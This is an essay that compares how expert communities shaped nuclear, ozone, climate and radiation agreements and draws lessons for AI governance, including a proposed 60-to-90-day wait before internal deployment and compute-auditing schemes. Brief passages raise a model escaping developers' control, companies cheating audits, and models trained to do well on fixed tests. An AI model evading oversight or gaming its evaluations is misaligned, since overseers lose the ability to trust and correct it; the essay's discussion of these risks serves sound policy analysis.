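The earlier cases are a test of Kalish's claim that governments can set aside even a strong expert community. Physicists, chemists and climate scientists all advised governments with interests of their own, and the results ranged from a rejected plan to a treaty that nearly eliminated the chemicals it covered.

| Case | Membership | Institutional access | Partisan positioning | Durability |
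|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1944–1954 | Bomb-project physicists, broadly agreed, with no Soviet members | Friends of leaders and a few committees | On the liberal side of the dispute over civilian control | The plan failed within a year, and most access ended by 1954 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1957–1996 | Physicists and seismologists, divided by laboratory and by nation | A White House committee, technical conferences, contacts in Moscow | Both parties in 1963, mostly Democratic by 1999 | The 1963 limits remain, but the full ban is not in force |
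| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | A coalition of American strategists and physicists | Government posts, Congress, East–West meetings | Both parties in 1972, mostly Democratic by the 1980s | 30 years |
| Ozone layer, since 1974 | Atmospheric scientists and officials from several countries | Posts in charge of the talks, then treaty panels | Mostly both parties | Since 1987, with stricter rules over time |
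| Climate treaties, since 1985 | Climate scientists worldwide, firmly agreed on causes | A panel whose summaries governments approve | Little tie to party, but opposition from oil exporters | Lasting goals, with weak effects on emissions |
| American climate policy, since 1988 | The same scientists, opposed by a few well-known physicists | Reviews for the EPA and Congress | Closely identified with Democrats | Rules change with the president |

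Agreement among the experts does not explain these results well. Climate scientists agree about the causes of warming more firmly than American strategists ever agreed about missile defence, yet the strategists got a treaty with strict limits. Cross expects cohesive communities to have more influence, but also expects persuasion to be harder when changing policy is expensive or rival groups offer conflicting evidence. These six communities faced different costs, so comparing them is not a fair test of cohesion.

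The way experts gain access to governments seems to affect how long governments consult them more than whether governments follow their advice. Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Nixon could each cut off scientists who depended on their goodwill. The ozone and climate panels answer to many governments, and both have operated for more than 35 years, but only the emissions that the ozone panels study have fallen steeply.

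Party support did not decide whether the United States first accepted an agreement. The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol under a Republican president. Under a Democratic president, it unanimously opposed the kind of treaty that Kyoto became. Party support is a better guide to what happened later. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement under Republican presidents, and most Republican senators voted against the full test ban. But a party may turn against an agreement because its drawbacks have grown, so the partisan split could be a result of some other problem.

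### Ozone and climate change

The same kinds of scientists studied ozone depletion and climate change, and the same UN bodies, the WMO and UNEP, organised much of their advice. CFCs and carbon dioxide both last a long time and spread around the world from wherever people release them. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann notes in *Ozone and climate governance* that regular measurements of carbon dioxide began in 1958, whereas research on stratospheric ozone took off only in the early 1970s. The response to ozone depletion was still faster, so the amount of research cannot explain the difference.

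Canan and colleagues credit part of the ozone treaty's success to the unedited advice of its panels. That advice can explain why governments later tightened the rules, but not why they signed the treaty in 1987, because the panels did not exist yet.

Governments also changed sides between the two problems. Britain and most of the European Community urged caution about cutting CFCs while the United States pressed for deep cuts, and on greenhouse gases the roles were reversed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that this reversal shows neither side was generally more devoted to science or to the environment, and that each supported the treaty that was cheap for it.

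The Kyoto targets fit his argument. By 1997 German emissions were already 10 per cent below their 1990 level, because East German industry had collapsed after reunification, and British emissions were 5 per cent below. The protocol allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had fallen to 70 per cent of that level. The United States, whose emissions had grown, accepted a cut of 7 per cent and would have borne most of the cost.

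### The 1946 plan and the test ban

The United States sought nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union in 1946 and again from 1958, but the technical preparation was very different. Five Americans wrote the 1946 plan, which covered everything from uranium mines to finished bombs. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 came from both blocs and studied only which explosions instruments could detect.

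The Geneva work did not produce a full test ban, but it pointed to a narrower ban on tests in the atmosphere, which needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The 1946 plan had no smaller version to fall back on, because an authority that owned only some of the world's uranium mines would not have protected anyone.

Preparation only partly explains why the 1963 treaty succeeded where the 1946 plan failed, because the treaty also required much less. Each side kept its bombs and went on testing underground, whereas the 1946 plan required the Soviet Union to stop trying to build a bomb while the United States still had some. Political conditions had also moved closer to those that Zaidi and Dafoe thought international control would have needed. By 1963 Stalin had been dead for ten years, and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles.

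### The missile treaty and the Montreal Protocol

Experts supplied the central idea of the ABM Treaty, that partial defences of cities encourage a first strike, and that of the Montreal Protocol, that CFCs destroy ozone. Critics later attacked both ideas, and the treaties had different ways of dealing with the attacks.

The ABM Treaty did have a procedure for change. According to NTI, an American nuclear security research organisation, a joint commission considered amendments and had to examine any change in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. The two governments amended the treaty in 1974 to reduce the number of permitted sites. But the commission consisted of the two governments' representatives, and either side could block a change. In 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to allow a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused. The next president withdrew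 under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews and majority decisions draw on reports from independent expert panels. Missile defence had no such panel, so when physicists disagreed about Reagan's programme, no body trusted by both the American and Soviet governments could judge between them.

A panel might not have saved the ABM Treaty, though. New information about ozone mostly gave governments reasons to tighten the rules, and falling costs made this easier. The pressure on the ABM Treaty was to loosen it, and Russia had no reason to agree. Governments may also accept majority decisions only where being outvoted is not dangerous. If so, Montreal's procedure was possible partly because its problem was easier.

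### Producers, substitutes and costs

Experts may matter little if the structure of a problem decides the outcome. Grundmann quotes Falkner's finding that five chemical companies in four countries dominated the production of CFCs. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, farms, vehicles and buildings in every country. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates this difference, since climate change has far more causes than ozone depletion and requires many more kinds of measures.

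Ozone depletion and climate change also differ in whether those most at risk could pay others to act. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, many of whom live in rich countries, and those countries could afford to help poorer ones avoid CFCs. On climate, Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims are relatively poor and cannot make meaningful payments to wealthy emitters.

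Sunstein compares what the two treaties were expected to be worth to the United States. The Montreal figures come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. He compiled the Kyoto figures, which are in 1990 dollars, from the work of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The last column divides benefits by costs, which avoids comparing dollars of different years.

| Action | American benefits | American costs | Benefit per dollar spent |
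|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | About $170 |
| Montreal's cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | About $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | About 4 cents |
| Kyoto's cuts by the United States alone | About zero | $325 billion | About zero |

Most of the benefit of the Montreal Protocol is lives saved. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs. American cuts alone would have delayed ozone loss. With those cuts, the ozone layer would have thinned by 10.4 per cent by 2050, compared with 15.7 per cent with no controls. But by 2100 it would have thinned by 49 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with no controls and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. The United States therefore had reason both to cut its own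 use and to want other countries in the treaty.

The Kyoto benefit was small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no trading. The cost in the table assumes trading among industrialised countries.

These figures support the structural explanation but have three weaknesses:

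- They were uncertain when officials used them. The Clinton administration's early analysis put Kyoto's cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family's energy bills, while a study paid for by industry put it at $2,700 per household. According to the editors' summary of the exchange, Magraw also criticised cost-benefit analysis as a reliable method.
- The senators who opposed a Kyoto-style treaty voted in July 1997, before negotiators had written the protocol and before Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000. Sunstein says only that officials had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. The evidence is better for Montreal, because the White House economists finished their study before Reagan chose his position.
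- Kyoto's poor ratio measures a treaty as well as a problem. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, of which Kyoto would have avoided $96 billion, or a little over 2 per cent. One reason was that negotiators had exempted developing countries. A broader treaty would have achieved more, although it would also have cost more.

The nuclear cases suggest that substitutes matter more than the number of producers. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and the plan still failed. Governments agreed to give something up when they could keep most of its benefits. After 1963 they could test underground instead of in the air, and in the 1990s American weapons laboratories could turn to computer simulation. After limiting missile defenses in 1972, both powers could still deter an attack with their missiles. Nothing could replace the bomb in 1946, and in 1997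 no cheap source of energy could replace coal and oil on the scale needed.

### What is left for experts to explain

Nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of restricting a technology until somebody identifies the harm it does. Before 1974, nobody could have counted ozone protection as a benefit of cutting CFCs, because nobody knew that CFCs destroyed ozone. Climate scientists also identified the harm from greenhouse gases, but governments did much less in response, so identifying the harm is necessary but not enough to bring about strong action.

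The experts' work also partly explains when governments acted on ozone. The producers and the possible substitutes were much the same throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but governments agreed to cuts only after the discovery of the ozone hole and the 1986 assessment changed what they expected to lose. State interests and domestic politics explain most of the timing of the nuclear treaties.

Experts had a clearer effect on how strict the ozone rules were. American estimates put the benefits so far above the costs that they could have justified a freeze, a 50 per cent cut or a complete ban. Sunstein accepts Parson's judgement that the most important factor was a group of activist American officials, several of them members of Haas's ozone community, who proposed an extreme position and held to it for months against growing opposition. The costs and benefits made a treaty attractive, and these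 officials pushed the compromise well beyond a freeze. On climate, experts influenced the goals more than the size of the cuts.

The form of an agreement also affects how much room experts have. Grundmann borrows a distinction between "tame" problems, which have an identifiable solution, and "wicked" ones, where people dispute even what success would mean. On ozone, governments could regulate the chemicals or wait, and once they chose to regulate, technical experts could work out how. On climate, he lists twelve options, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism, many of which contradict each other. Many governments have since adopted net-zero emissions as a goal, which gives climate policy a clearer measure of success. They still disagree about the means, and scientific findings alone cannot settle that.

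### Radiation protection

If costs and substitutes set the limits and experts fill in the details, the same pattern should appear in a case outside these six. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), founded in 1928, recommends how much radiation workers and the public may safely receive, but it has no legal power over anyone. ICRP's *Governance* describes it as an independent charity and a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries.

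Governments often follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection. In 1990 it cut the annual limit it recommends for workers from 50 to an average of 20 millisieverts, a unit of radiation dose. The European Union wrote the lower limit into law, while American regulators kept the old one. The commission's opponents, both anti-nuclear and pro-industry, also treat its advice as important. NIRS's *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, a page by an American anti-nuclear group, calls the commission "self-appointed" and pro-nuclear but adds that countries often turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. World Nuclear Association's *The Need for a Robust Basis for Changes to Radiological Protection Recommendations* argues that changes that could harm the nuclear industry need to bring a clear benefit to society.

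A small number of producers cannot explain this success, since hospitals, factories and power stations all over the world use radiation. National interest can explain more of it. A government that limits doses protects its own workers and patients whatever other countries do, so it gains nothing by waiting for them to act. The limits also let hospitals and power stations keep operating. Governments accepted the commission's dose limits during the same years when they could not agree to stop the nuclear tests that spread radioactive fallout. Unlike the dose limits, a test ban affected their military security.

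Many governments took their radiation limits from one private commission because it offered a ready-made number from recognised specialists, and few governments had the expertise to produce a better one. National interest does not explain this. Rivals and critics also influenced the number. In the 1950s the commission's members had reason to tighten their advice because other professional bodies might otherwise have taken over their role, which partly supports Krebs's suspicion that experts serve their own careers. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a Senate subcommittee that the American limits were too loose. Public worry about reactors and new calculations of the doses received by Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors added to the pressure for stricter limits. Without this pressure, the commission might have kept limits it had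 considered adequate.

### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. Sunstein gives the same warning about his own comparison, which has "only two data points". The cases also influenced one another. According to a post on the University of Oxford politics blog, climate negotiators took the ozone agreements as a model because those had succeeded. Some of the same physicists took part in the debates over the test ban and missile defence, and those at the Marshall Institute also took part in the debate over climate change.

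Scholars mostly study cases that became famous. The cases here include a famous failure, the 1946 plan, but expert groups that governments ignored leave few records and attract few historians. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, describes a less famous failure. Specialists across Europe wanted governments to assess whether new medical treatments were worth their price. In Poland they trained ministry officials, gained influential positions in the ministry and persuaded the minister. A similar group in the Czech Republic failed.

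Löblová lists several possible reasons for failures of this kind, including lack of access, rival groups, a politically sensitive subject and officials who felt no need for advice, but leaves it to further research to decide among them. Whether an effort counts as a failure also depends on when it is judged. In 2018 she could treat the long effort to create a common European system as largely unsuccessful, but the European Union passed a law on it in 2021.

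Participants such as von Hippel, Stever and Andersen wrote much of the history, and the rival explanation also relies partly on a participant's account. Sunstein's evidence that the White House economists' study broke the deadlock over ozone includes a statement by Benedick, who led the American delegation and had good reason to remember the treaty as economically sound.

The favourable conditions also tended to occur together. The ozone case had few producers, available substitutes, large benefits, experts in official posts and support from both parties, while American climate policy has had almost none of these. A better test of their separate effects would need a case where some of the conditions were present without the others, such as a problem that was cheap to solve but deeply divided the experts, or an expensive one on which a united group of experts ran the negotiations. None of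 the six cases is a clear example of either.

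## What the AI safety community can and cannot take from these cases

AI has some of the conditions that helped past experts gain influence but lacks others. A handful of companies build the most capable models, much as five chemical companies dominated the production of CFCs. But those models have no cheap substitute, experts disagree about how dangerous they are, and no instrument can settle the question. The earlier cases suggest that AI safety experts may still gain influence by agreeing on narrow claims that others can check, developing verification methods before anyone needs them, holding posts both inside and outside government, keeping in contact with experts in rival states, avoiding identification with one political party, and writing procedures for revision into law.

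### Why an imperfect analogy can still help

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, on subjects from the first attempts to control the bomb to the safety rules for power stations. Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software with thousands of uses and private companies build it. Hatz replies that most of these works do not depend on a close resemblance. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rival powers might hold each other back from building superintelligence. Others draw warnings, for example that the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan as a way to lock in the American lead. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

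A past case can be informative even if it fits AI poorly. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most studies of the idea stress its limits, partly because inspectors can count uranium far more easily than they can monitor software. Hatz treats the poor fit as a useful result.

Hatz selected only works that draw lessons from a nuclear case, so the review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how often it misleads them. Hatz also notes that which period of nuclear history is most relevant may change faster than scholars can publish.

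In a 2019 article on military AI, the legal scholar Maas drew three lessons from nuclear arms control. The first is that norms can slow a weapon's spread when institutions adopt them. The second is that organised epistemic communities can "effectively catalyze" arms control. The third is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when their operators are careful, so promises of "meaningful human control" offer little protection.

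The record supports a modest version of the claim about epistemic communities. American strategists supplied the central idea of the ABM Treaty, but Nixon's troubles at home determined when he signed it. The experts helped along an agreement that governments already had other reasons to make. Maas's subject, military AI, is easier to govern in one respect, because armed forces buy and command their own weapons, whereas companies own the general-purpose models.

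### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

CFCs had a few uses, and other chemicals could replace them, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. Banning advanced models would mean losing their benefits in medicine and science, while regulating one use would not affect the others. Governments have mostly accepted limits that let them keep a technology's benefits, so the most promising option for AI may be to limit how companies develop the most capable new models while leaving older models in use.

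Most of the physicists who argued for international control had worked for the government that owned the bomb, whereas AI companies are private and own both the models and the evidence about them. DuPont is a closer precedent, but it had more expensive substitutes for CFCs to sell, and an AI company that accepts limits has no equivalent product. It may still gain if a law makes its rivals pay for safeguards it already has, which is one reason critics distrust Anthropic's proposals.

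Estimates of the risk vary widely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that many years of slowdown would be needed. According to several of the works Hatz reviewed, AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create a common view of the danger. Negotiators completed the ozone treaty even though they had seen forecasts of ozone loss shrink severalfold, but by then chemists agreed on the reaction that destroys ozone. AI researchers have no equally settled account of how training would produce a model that its developers could not control.

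Ozone experts also had an agreed measure. Anyone with the right instrument could measure CFCs and chlorine in the air. In AI, by contrast, the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR. The nearest equivalent to chlorine may be computing power, which people can count, but it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Computer chips also give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a thief can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

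The last difference is pace. The ozone panels report about every four years and the climate panel every six or seven. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow and writes that in four years, models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the software written at the leading AI developers. Even fast assessments lag behind the technology. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models as they stood on 15 July and appeared 113 days later, on 5 November.

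### Agree on narrow, checkable claims

In 1986 EPA officials could say that CFC production had to fall by about 85 per cent to stop chlorine from accumulating. Other governments could check that figure, and people who disagreed about the eventual loss of ozone could still accept it. The AI safety community's best equivalents are tests of whether a model can help with a specified harm, such as a cyberattack.

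The AI safety community has no such claim yet about slowing AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition is clear, but people can still disagree about how to specify that level.

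Members also disagree about the method. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two forum users, elifland and romeo (2026), compare two options. One caps the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, and the other requires a delay before new models may help with research. Elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap but would support whichever is clearly more feasible. Their willingness to accept either option is one answer to Dunlop's question about what members of an expert community would give up to keep an ally.

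A narrow claim can miss the main danger, and this is more likely with AI because it has so many uses. The 1972 Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons likewise covers only one of the model's thousands of uses.

### Develop verification before anyone needs it

The Geneva experts of 1958 had data from only one underground explosion, and it took another 21 years for instruments to detect a Soviet test of half a kiloton. The AI safety community has less time, but it has started work on verification. A study by Baker, included in Hatz's review, examined nuclear verification and argued that an AI treaty might be no harder to verify than a nuclear one if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

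The evidence that the AI safety community needs stays inside companies. Stations in South Korea and Japan could measure illegal CFC-11 from China without anyone's permission because the wind carried it to them. An inspector who wants to learn how a company uses its models needs the company's consent or a law. METR's team had consent to examine AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, and it saw internal data on unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Anthropic said publication could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but outside scientists cannot check conclusions without seeing the evidence. They had the same problem in the 1940s and again in 1959.

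### Hold posts inside government as well as outside

Nixon could abolish his Science Advisory Committee because it depended on him, but Bethe and Garwin had enough standing outside government to make their case to the Senate. The officials who ran the ozone talks had more influence than either man because they drafted the American position. The AI safety community has people inside government, in the British and American institutes and congressional offices, and outside it, in universities and groups such as METR.

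Some of the most useful posts in AI, however, are inside companies, whose staff work with models before anyone outside sees them. METR's team entered Anthropic by agreement, and an evaluator whose host can end the arrangement is not much more secure than an adviser whom a president can dismiss. METR did have one protection that Garwin lacked. The White House kept his report on the supersonic airliner secret while Nixon's science adviser played down its criticisms, whereas METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR has also criticised the company in public, finding in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence (METR, 2026).

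Amodei's proposed law would make access for evaluators compulsory. Parekh reports that Amodei modelled it on bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks. The law would give evaluators a legal status closer to that of the ozone panels.

### Keep contact with experts in rival states

American scientists put seismometers in Kazakhstan because von Hippel and Velikhov already knew each other. Chinese AI researchers attended the Bletchley summit, and the American and Chinese governments now have a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

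Contact may be harder to turn into cooperation in AI. Hatz describes a study by Ding of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more trust sharing it required, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Many AI safety methods are complex in this way, and some of the people who know them best work for companies with trade secrets to protect.

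The balance of power is a further obstacle. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, with about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. But the United States also had a large lead in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage, and that a nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. The lead that makes it easier for the United States to slow down could also make China see an American offer as an attempt to lock in that lead.

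### Avoid identification with one party

American climate policy changes with the president, but the 2020 law on HFCs, which both parties supported, has lasted. The experiments on endorsements also suggest that backing a candidate reduces trust more than backing a policy does. AI safety still has supporters in both parties, although Democrats sponsored all three state laws.

Climate scientists could at least decide how they spoke in public, but the AI safety community includes companies that pay for election campaigns, so researchers who stay neutral may suffer for a donor's choices. Amodei's timing creates a similar risk, because he published his outline of a federal law about five weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democratic control makes such a law easier to pass but also easier to portray as a Democratic project. According to Parekh, people in Washington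 called his September essay a hoax. Sponsors from both parties would help, as Baucus and Chafee did on CFCs.

### Write revision procedures into law

The members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by majority vote, whereas any change to the ABM Treaty needed both governments' consent, and the United States eventually withdrew. The AI proposals of 2026 share some of Montreal's flexibility. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period he proposes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law to set mainly minimum requirements, which states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

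A review every four years would be too slow for AI, since several generations of models could appear in between. News about ozone mostly gave governments reasons to tighten the rules, but a rival's progress in AI could lead a government to loosen them, as missile threats did with the ABM Treaty. If the statute set a minimum that an agency could raise but not lower, weakening it would require a vote in Congress.

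### A worked example: the wait of 60 to 90 days

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. During Anthropic's own 14-day experiment, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work.

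The proposal is narrower than a pause, which makes it easier to accept. An official who doubts that AI could escape human control may still agree that testers need time. But applying the rule would require someone to establish:

- whether a new model is significantly more capable, and compared with which earlier model
- when the wait begins
- what the company does with the model in the meantime

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to establish the starting date. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, which could start at 10 and rise to 90.

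She or he would also compare each version with the last model that completed its wait. Suppose the law requires a wait for a gain of 10 per cent or more on some agreed test, and a company releases a series of versions to its own staff, each 5 per cent better than the one before. If each were compared only with the previous version, none would ever have to wait. But the second version is 10.25 per cent better than the last model that completed its wait, so the rule applies to it.

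Checking how the company uses the model is harder, because a hash identifies a model but not the work it does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method for measuring how companies divide their computing power, which Dean and Larsen think could also verify a wait. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the model and the computing time. It would sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and work that does not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the figures. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

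They admit that the line between the two kinds of work is hard to draw. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, might be safety research, but it could also make the next model better at research. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under Anthropic's exemption for safety work, the same job might go ahead during the wait.

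A federal agency would have to oversee the auditors and the evaluators inside companies. The American testing institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a natural candidate, but it would need legal powers and enough staff to question a company's classifications. The wait in the proposed law would bind only companies within American jurisdiction. Lifland and colleagues think domestic limits would still slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models available to copy would be less capable. But Beijing would have no independent way to confirm that American companies were waiting.

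### How much time the wait would buy

Researchers have tried to estimate how much such waits would delay very powerful AI. Lifland estimates median delays to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
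|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not given | Not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | Not given |

The two sets of results are similar, but they only weakly confirm each other because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the figures are.

Gould and Bostock explain why the delays are so short. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This also helps to explain why a company could accept the rule. Similarly, governments could accept the 1963 test ban because they could go on testing underground. But a wait that disrupts companies' work so little will probably not slow them much.

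Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 126-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. It would also be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. Lifland supports the wait anyway, partly as practice in slowing AI development, and wants it to be longer. The Montreal negotiators took a similar approach, starting with a cut too small to solve the problem and a procedure for making it larger. The wait may also be too short for its stated purpose, since METR's review of the July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered.

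### Where the experts might split

AI researchers already disagree over which data to trust about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, much as the seismologists disagreed over their data in 1959.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

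The threshold, which is two, falls within that range, so whether Anthropic has crossed it can depend on which data are used. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

A legally required wait would raise the stakes of such choices. Company scientists would have reason to fear an unnecessary delay, and safety researchers a dangerous model escaping the rule. As in 1959, each group might in good faith demand stronger proof of the conclusion it feared. If the company also held most of the data, as Anthropic does now, its critics could not test its choices.

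The agency could reduce this problem by settling the tests, the comparison models and the formula before a company trains a new model. It could try the formula on many earlier models, whereas the Geneva experts had one explosion to work from. But fixed tests go out of date as models improve, and companies could train models to do well on them. The procedure for revising the law would therefore have to cover the tests as well as the length of the wait, and experts from outside the companies would need a formal role in choosing replacement tests.

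### Quiet advice, public pressure or the companies

Members of the AI safety community also disagree about how to get such a measure adopted. Some prefer to advise officials quietly, some want to rouse the public, and others work through the companies.

Those who favour quiet advice can point to the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose dose limits many governments adopted because it had a number ready, and to Killian's committee, which was available when Sputnik alarmed Eisenhower. Leicht expects policymakers to try to slow AI soon, perhaps after an accident, and to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a better one. Advisers who stay out of campaigns are also harder to associate with a party. But officials can ignore them, as Johnson did in 1967 when he approved a missile defence that his science advisers had told him would not work against a Soviet attack.

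Public pressure can give officials a reason to act when advice alone does not. Fear of fallout helped produce the Senate's large majority for the test ban treaty in 1963, and residents' protests made Nixon move missile defence sites away from cities. The most demanding version for AI is SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Its supporters want OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees to stop building towards superintelligence without waiting for rivals to do the same, and to warn the public. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. If, as he assumes, there are six more generations of models before humans lose control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

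If the danger is as great and as close as Häggström thinks, his moral argument is strong, but it leaves open what the remaining companies would do. The AI Futures Project researchers also want a pause, and they would use the pause to seek a deal with China. The fallout protests suggest another difficulty. People feared the radioactive dust, and the treaty removed most of it without ending the tests. A public movement on AI could likewise end in a law about jobs or misinformation that does not address the risks this community cares about most.

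Amodei argues for working through companies because good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. The history of safety frameworks supports his argument, since other companies adopted them after Anthropic did and California then made them compulsory. Companies can also act before any legislature votes. Anthropic, for example, adopted the 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

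Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by competing at the front, draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the method partly works for companies that are not ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommended as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The company went public in November, so that pressure is unlikely to ease. DuPont, too, promised early to stop making CFCs if research showed a significant threat, but it did so only 14 years after Rowland and Molina's paper, when regulation was already on the way.

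All three kinds of pressure helped to restrict CFCs. Consumers and state legislatures turned against spray cans, officials had the 85 per cent figure ready, and DuPont decided it could accept limits. In AI, polls already show public concern, and some company leaders are asking for regulation. Definitions and measurements that a law could rely on are much scarcer, so the community has good reason to put more effort into them, even though quiet expert work has rarely been enough to get a law passed.
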